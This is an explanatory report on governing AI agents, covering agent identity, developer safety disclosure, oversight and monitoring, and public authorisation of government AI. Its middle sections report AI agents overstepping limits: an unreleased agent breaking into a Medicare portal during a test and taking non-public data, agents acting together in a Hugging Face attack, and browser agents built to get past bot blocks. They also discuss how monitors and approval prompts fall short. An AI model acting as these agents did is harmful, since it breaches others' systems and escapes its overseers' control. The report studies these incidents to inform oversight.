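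In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) explain that a dishonest operator could register a valid identity, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace the model. They propose combining a cryptographic identity with a fingerprint of the model, checks on its behaviour over time, and a time-limited link to a responsible person, and they prove that this would detect certain kinds of tampering under stated assumptions. But a legitimate update would also change the fingerprint, so a supplier that updates its model every week would have to renew the identity just as often.

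Few agents identified themselves reliably at the end of 2025. Of 30 prominent agents, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Browser agents often ignored the file that lists what automated visitors may access on a website, and some were designed to get past systems that block bots. Developers of browser agents argue that an agent acting for a user should have the user's access. Even if they are right, the website still can't tell whose agent is visiting.

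### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes from university researchers and collaborators, not the companies whose products it covers. The researchers looked for 45 kinds of information about each agent, using public sources and correspondence with developers. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (17%).

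Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no published information about outside testing. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model it runs on. Most agents didn't tell users or other people by default that they were AI.

The researchers didn't test the agents, so a blank entry may mean that a company has a safeguard but hasn't published it. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies provided substantive comments. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls safety disclosure "dangerously lagging", but the index doesn't measure how dangerous the agents are. The index also covers only products available to the public, so it would have left out the unreleased models behind that summer's break-ins.

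Nearly all the agents in AI Agent Index use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so three companies have the technical ability to cut off most of these agents. But one company may supply the model, another may build the agent and a third may run it, and AI Agent Index finds that no single company in this chain is clearly responsible for what the agent does.

### How much freedom users give their agents

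Companies have the best usage data because they can see what their customers do. The Decoder reports that, in figures published by Anthropic, new users of its programming agent Claude Code let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the same study, the share rises to over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions in advance but step in more often while the agent is working.

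Anthropic says that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, but the averages don't rule out that they were also paying less attention.

The median stretch of work lasts 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than about 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous October. They later became somewhat shorter, perhaps because many new users had joined. Such long stretches are rare for a single user, but a company whose agents complete a million stretches a day would have about 1,000 of them to monitor.

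Approval requests may provide less oversight than they appear to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and some 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking before it ran commands on their computer.

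Most of the requests may be harmless, so a 3% rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness. But people probably find a plan easier to judge than a long series of small steps, so officers at the benefits agency might catch more errors if they reviewed the agent's plan for a batch of claims, along with a few unusual payments, instead of approving every step.

Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a classifier checks actions so that users have fewer to approve. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that people tire of constant requests and that auto mode is better, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. Anthropic benefits if customers let its agents do more, so outsiders should check such results.

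These figures cover one company's programming agent, and they describe how people treat agents, not interactions between agents. In the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents acted together, but this was a single incident in one company's test, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents from different companies jointly cause harm.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medicine spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent accessed non-public statistics and parts of the portal's program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

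| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
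| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it searched its records after the Hugging Face attack. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

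OpenAI then waited another 29 days, a delay it attributes to "validating and investigating the facts" in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later apologised and said it is better to warn people "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

California's current 15-day reporting limit and the proposed 48-hour limit give a sense of how much a deadline would have helped if the clock had started on 12 August:

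| Reporting limit | Latest date for notice | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| 48 hours | 14 August | 56 |

The 48-hour limit would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks. But the agency would still have waited eight weeks, because reporting deadlines start only when a company notices a breach. Detecting the breach on the day it happened would have saved twice as much time as the 48-hour limit.

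Californian law probably wouldn't have applied to this breach because, according to CalMatters, it defines a catastrophic risk as an event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or damage. The law also requires companies to report to public authorities, so an Australian agency would have to rely on someone in California to forward the warning. A rule designed for cases like this would require the company to notify the affected organisation directly. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

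OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet activity. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of a single case, but it suggests that better detection makes short notification deadlines achievable.

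Searching old records is slow and expensive. By early October, OpenAI was using around 7,000 specialised chips to review about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had notified more than 100 organisations of cybersecurity incidents.

Services Australia also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day, and nobody saw the message for 35.5 hours, which is most of a 48-hour limit. OpenAI could have contacted a named official, and the agency could have monitored the inbox around the clock.

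On 18 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". The portal had already been offline for three days, so attackers could no longer exploit the flaw there. If companies and victims can both delay publication, other agencies will learn about a new kind of attack much later.

The breach also shows that a pattern can be hard to see in one organisation's records. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it broke into the Medicare portal. Yet the government's first account described the agent's visits to other sites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If the agent had carried an ID, the two organisations could have matched their records and contacted OpenAI. They would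 still have needed a reason to compare records, and an agent that is breaking in may not present its ID.

### Privacy and the power of platforms

A system for tracing fraudsters' agents can also trace other people's agents. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. A claimant's agent might contact a doctor, a debt charity and a lender, and anyone who combined their records could learn a great deal about the claimant. A government could also force deployers to reveal who was using particular agents.

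One safeguard is to disclose as little as possible. The agency might learn only that a real person is responsible for an agent, while a trusted intermediary keeps the name and releases it for legal action. But thieves could steal the intermediary's database, and once an organisation has received a name, the disclosure can't be undone. It is safer to require IDs only where agents can do serious harm, for example by making large payments or contacting people. A claimant's agent asking about opening hours wouldn't need one.

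Companies that run ID systems could also use them against competitors by refusing to recognise their IDs. Chan and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which has encouraged messaging services to work together, as a possible model for preventing this. Early choices matter because a widely used standard is hard to replace. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it offline worldwide, because the internet's routing system couldn't verify the provider's instructions. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that can verify them.

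Decentralised identifiers avoid giving one company control of the registry. But Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can create valid identifiers at almost no cost, so the agency would also need the link to a responsible person. That link would bring back some of the privacy risk.

### Too many alerts

Suppose the agency and its claimants run agents that take a million recorded actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are correct. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 84 staff hours a day, and staff may start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

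The agency could use AI to sort the alerts first, but more capable monitors cost more to run, and cheaper ones may miss more. Agents can also write convincing false incident reports, which an attacker could use to distract a regulator. Requiring anyone who files a report to verify their identity would make this harder, but it could deter an employee who needs to report a problem anonymously.

Managers face a similar limit on how many people they can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues say that organisations need to find out how many agents one person can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors, and that the number will depend on the task. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest comparing the growth of a system's reach with the capacity to review it. The agency could apply this by giving its agents no new tools while the backlog of alerts is above a set limit.

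### Agents outside the system

An agent that someone runs on their own computer has no deployer to receive complaints or shut it down. The people and agents that deal with it may be the only ones able to report what it does. Services can limit any damage by restricting agents without IDs, for example by slowing their requests. Chan and colleagues recommend that services still let these agents in. Otherwise, people who run their own agents would have to pay a company to do it for them. A free, automated service that issues IDs, like the one that issues security certificates to websites, could help.

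Even with a widely used ID system, a determined fraudster could borrow someone else's ID or pay that person to file the claims. The agency would still need checks that don't rely on IDs, such as searching for claims that share a bank account.

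## Surveys and experiments on public authorisation

The benefits agency could test its agent thoroughly and trace every claim the agent handles without finding out whether claimants accept it. Social authorisation requires a legal mandate, fair procedure and acceptance by the people affected. A procedure is fair if people hear about the system before it affects them, have some influence over how the institution uses it, and can challenge its decisions. People can accept a system even if they would have preferred something else.

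A good test result does not establish that an AI agent has legal authority, gives reasons for its decisions or has the public's trust. Robodebt's software did its arithmetic correctly, but the debts were still unlawful. An agent with clear statutory authority could still refuse claims without giving reasons. Even if an agent is lawful and well explained, claimants who distrust it may stop telling the agency about changes in their income, which would make the agent's decisions worse.

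### A lawful programme that patients rejected

England's care.data programme failed even though it had a legal mandate. It would have copied data from general practitioners' (GPs') records to a national body every month, for research, planning and other purposes. It didn't involve an AI agent, but the government was taking a new power over almost everyone's medical records.

According to *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015), the Health and Social Care Act 2012 allowed a new body to obtain identifiable patient data. GPs' contracts required them to send the data unless a patient opted out.

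According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, the public learned about this from a leaflet sent to 26.5 million households. It wasn't addressed to patients by name, so people could easily mistake it for junk mail. It explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, although the new body had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. The leaflet didn't include an opt-out form.

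Within weeks, patients and doctors objected so strongly that NHS England suspended the programme in February 2014. NHS England closed it in July 2016, after a review by the National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, proposed a new way for patients to opt out.

Carter and colleagues explain the failure of care.data with the idea of a "social licence", which writers on business ethics have applied to mining companies. A mining company can meet every legal requirement and still face protests and delays if local people think it is behaving badly. Carter and colleagues argue that care.data lacked such a licence for three reasons. The government gave people few signs that they could trust the programme. The programme changed what patients expected of their GP, who had always kept their records private. And it was unclear whether the programme served the public good, since one of its stated aims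 was economic growth.

Carter and colleagues point out that people who join medical studies seldom rely on the details of the information sheet. They look for signs that the institution is trustworthy and that taking part won't make them look foolish. A better leaflet might therefore not have prevented the failure Carter and colleagues were explaining. But because they were explaining it after the fact, they can't show that more consultation would have prevented it either.

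Experts had also misjudged how far public support extended. In 2006, the Academy of Medical Sciences claimed that the public strongly approved of research using medical records and argued that cautious officials were holding such research back. But much of the evidence of patients' support came from people who had agreed to join a particular study, often about their own illness. *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data* similarly distinguishes broad support for reusing health data from support for reusing GP records, which can cover several generations of a family.

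The benefits agency could repeat this mistake by treating general approval of "AI in public services" as approval for an agent that refuses claims.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. He promised that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, which would become completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The government gave no details of how people would oversee Diella. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama also said he was not delegating final decisions. That contradicts his promise if awarding a tender means deciding who wins it.

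Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the "virtual minister" made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud. Thirty-nine of them asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it.

The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. They said that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the law gives to officials, and that the official who holds a power stays responsible for what the AI does. The court also wanted institutions to be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

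Legally, Albania never gave Diella a public office. But the Constitutional Court did not decide whether a government may call an AI system a minister. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the majority found that the decrees set no general rule it could review and that the politicians had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that the title was more than a matter of image.

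The dissenting judges have a point, because a title affects what people think they can challenge. If a computer program called a "minister" rejects a company's bid, the company may not realise that an official is still responsible for the decision.

Diella apparently still wasn't awarding tenders in November 2026. In a speech published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said work on a new electronic procurement system was ready to begin. Under the plan, Diella would oversee steps such as drafting specifications and evaluating bids, while people would make the decisions. He announced a second AI system, Gjoni, at the same event. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". If the government keeps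 that promise, losing bidders will have a fairer procedure than the one it first described.

Acceptance may be harder to win. By February 2026, anti-corruption prosecutors had placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest. El País reports that the accusations range from rigging tenders to kidnapping a businessman to make him withdraw from one. The agency was still under investigation when Diella completed its first year, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

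These accusations are against people rather than the software, and the courts have yet to decide them. But bidders have to trust whoever controls Diella's data and instructions, and no accuracy test could give them that trust. El País quotes mainly politicians, academics and activists, so it's hard to say how many Albanians object.

### An experiment on trust and control

Few studies test how people react when they learn that a government has handed work to AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom from an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds reading each of three short descriptions of government work, one on taxes, one on welfare and one on bail.

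The researchers randomly varied who did the work. In some descriptions officials did it, and in others AI did it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. The remaining descriptions added a paragraph about one problem with AI: the government could no longer manage without it, people could not fully contest its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

After each description, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "you can trust the government to make quick and good decisions" and "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

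| Description | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the government depends on it | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but people can't fully contest decisions | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but its reasoning is hidden | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

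Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.62), but it also increased people's sense that they had lost control by 0.36 points (0.24 to 0.48). An agency that asked only about trust would have missed this increase.

Each added problem affected the feeling of lost control much more than AI with benefits alone did, and more than cancelled the gain in trust. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

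Among those who read about officials, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% of those who read only about AI's benefits. Wuttke and colleagues think the description of these benefits largely satisfied the demand for AI, so fewer people wanted more. The feeling of lost control could also explain some of the difference.

Some of the gain in trust may come from the wording of the questions, since one of the two trust statements mentions quick decisions and participants had just read about a more efficient service. The study also didn't describe human officials with the same faults, so we can't tell how much of the reaction was to AI and how much was to unaccountable government. People might be just as unhappy about a human tax office whose decisions they couldn't challenge.

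### Whether an appeal would help

The results suggest that people care about appeals and being able to withdraw a system. In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read about the problem of contesting AI were less likely to agree that they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state. Those who read about dependence on AI were more likely to think that the government could no longer function without it.

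But the experiment tested only how people react when they hear that these protections are weak or missing, not whether adding an appeal, a human reviewer or a way to withdraw the system restores acceptance. People might welcome an appeal, or take it as a sign that the agency expects many mistakes.

The benefits agency could test this by describing its agent to four groups of claimants. One group would read only about the agent. The other three would each also read that claimants can appeal to an officer, that an officer reviews every refusal, or that the agency will withdraw the agent if its error rate passes 3%. Given the spread of answers in the British study, the agency would need roughly 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in the feeling of lost control.

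A positive result would still need care, because claimants can be reassured by an appeal that rarely succeeds or by an officer who approves refusals without reading them. The agency should describe only protections that exist, and publish how often appeals and reviews change a decision.

### Why approval can fade

Wuttke and colleagues predict "failure by success". A government adopts AI, services improve and trust rises, so the government uses AI more widely. People then become more aware that officials have lost the skills to do the work themselves, or that complaints have no effect, and trust falls.

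The survey took a median of 6.5 minutes and did not follow anyone over time, so this remains a prediction and the study can't show how long the effects last. The researchers reported their results in May 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People who have read about that break-in may react differently to the same descriptions.

Even so, the prediction gives the agency a reason not to rely on a single survey at launch, when claimants would have heard about faster payments but few would have tried to appeal. The agency should repeat the survey after a year and include people whose claims it refused. If it surveys only current recipients, it will leave out many of the people with the most reason to object.

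A general poll can also hide opposition among claimants. Suppose a tenth of adults claim the benefit, and 30% of them approve of the agent, compared with 60% of other adults. A poll of 1,000 adults would show about 57% approval, even though most claimants object. It would include only about 100 claimants, so the margin of error for their approval rate would be about 9 percentage points. The agency would have to survey more claimants and report their answers separately.

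### Why use is not consent

People can worry about AI and still use it often. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and a company might cite such numbers as evidence that the public has accepted AI.

Such numbers are evidence that people find a product useful. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a benefits form can ignore the answer. That person has not agreed to let the same model refuse a neighbour's claim, and the neighbour may never have used it. Similarly, patients who visited their GP in 2014 were not agreeing to a national database.

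Use is even weaker evidence of consent when people have no good alternative. If 95% of claimants use the agent, but the only other option is a phone line with an hour's wait, the figure may mostly reflect how bad the phone line is. Letting claimants ask for an officer instead would make their choice more meaningful, as long as doing so didn't delay their money by weeks.

### Ways to obtain authorisation

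Legislation has the strongest claim to provide a mandate, because voters can remove legislators and courts can enforce the limits in a statute. But an old statute may cover systems that nobody had in mind when it was passed. When Parliament allowed a computer to make benefit decisions in 1998, its members could hardly have considered a language model that reads bank statements. A new statute could specify which decisions the agent may make, who may suspend it and when its mandate expires.

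A consultation lets people raise problems that legislators and engineers have missed. But organisations with paid staff find it easier to respond than someone struggling to pay the rent, and the agency can ignore the answers. The agency should consult before it signs the contract, while it can still change the design, and then explain which changes it made. Carter and colleagues note that the public had few opportunities to influence care.data.

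In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people spend several days hearing evidence and discussing it before making recommendations. Their views should be better informed than answers given after 30 seconds of reading. But whoever organises the assembly chooses the question and the witnesses. In the example above, an assembly of 100 adults would include only about ten claimants, so the organisers would need to invite more.

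A citizens' assembly normally can't authorise anything itself. Ireland's recommended liberal abortion laws in 2017, but changing the constitution took a referendum in 2018. The benefits agency would similarly need a minister or Parliament to act on an assembly's recommendations.

### Licences for deployment

Another option is to require a licence for each use of an AI system. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a score for deciding whether to grant one. The score applies to a particular use in a particular place, so the agency's agent might get a licence to draft letters but not to refuse claims.

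The AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) consists of five numbers from 0 to 100:

- Risk (R) covers the probability and severity of harm.
- Alignment (A) covers how well the system follows its intended goals and the rules.
- Externality (E) covers effects on third parties, such as discrimination.
- Control (C) covers how reliably people can override the system or shut it down.
- Auditability (T) covers whether its records are complete and trustworthy.

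The default rule for high-risk uses approves a system only if its lowest score is high enough:

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

Here τ is the threshold the jurisdiction sets for that kind of use. Suppose τ is 80, and the benefits agent scores 95, 90, 88, 70 and 92. Its average is 87, but it doesn't get a licence because its control score of 70 is below τ, and high accuracy can't make up for a shutdown procedure that doesn't work.

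When safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also pass. A control score of 84 with an interval from 77 to 91 would therefore fail.

An approved system gets a digitally signed certificate with a defined scope, conditions and an expiry date. Regulators can suspend or revoke the certificate after an incident, or if the system changes beyond its approved scope. Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme by refusing to cover systems without a certificate.

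Saparning hasn't tested the scheme on any real system or explained how a test result becomes a score. He defines Risk as expected harm, yet a system needs a high Risk score to pass. He probably means a safety score, since elsewhere he treats a falling Risk score as a sign that a system is getting worse, but a regulator would have to correct the definition.

The formula is also ambiguous, because Saparning allows a separate threshold for each of the five scores but compares only the lowest score with them. Suppose control must reach 90 and the others 70. A system that scores 95 for control and 75 for everything else meets every threshold, but its lowest score, 75, is below the 90 required for control. The regulator would need to compare each score with its own threshold.

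Saparning relies on cryptographic hashes to expose fake audits. A hash works like a fingerprint for a document, so it can show that someone altered an audit after filing it, but not that the auditor lied when writing it.

None of the five scores measures whether the people affected accept the system. A programme like care.data, with secure servers and good records, might pass all of them. Adding a sixth score for public approval would not solve this, because the agency could raise it with an advertising campaign. A licence could instead require evidence of a legal mandate, a consultation and a working appeals process. The legislature, or a body answerable to it, would also have to set the thresholds. Saparning expects whoever runs the certification system to gain market power from it, which is a good reason not to leave those decisions to a private certifier.

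### Experts and the public

One objection is that the public is a poor judge of technical risk. Most people can't estimate how often an agent will misread a bank statement, and in the British experiment, adding a single paragraph could greatly change respondents' answers. If the agency rejected a safe agent because of a frightening news story, claimants might wait weeks longer for their money.

This is a good reason not to let a poll determine the agent's error rate. But deciding which errors matter most isn't a purely technical question. Suppose the agency must choose between two agents that each decide 10,000 claims a week:

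| Agent | Wrongful refusals | Overpayments | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 30 | 150 | 98.5% |
| Second | 50 | 200 | 250 | 97.5% |

The first agent scores higher on an ordinary accuracy test because the test treats every error as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.4 times as bad as an overpayment, the second agent does less harm. Engineers can count the errors, but their expertise doesn't equip them to weigh a family's missed rent against a loss to taxpayers. Claimants know much more than engineers do about what a missed payment does to a household.

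People let experts make some decisions for them, such as approving an aircraft's design, within limits set by a legislature and under officials whom the public can challenge. The reverse objection, that experts have no right to authorise a system on other people's behalf, would make government impossible if taken literally. Experts' authority still has limits. The Academy of Medical Sciences, for example, could advise on the value of medical records for research, but it could not consent for the patients.

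Even if most voters would accept an agent that wrongly refuses disabled claimants more often than others, the agency would still have to obey discrimination law. It could choose between the two agents by having engineers measure the errors, asking claimants and taxpayers how they would weigh them, and having a minister publish the chosen weights and answer for them in Parliament.
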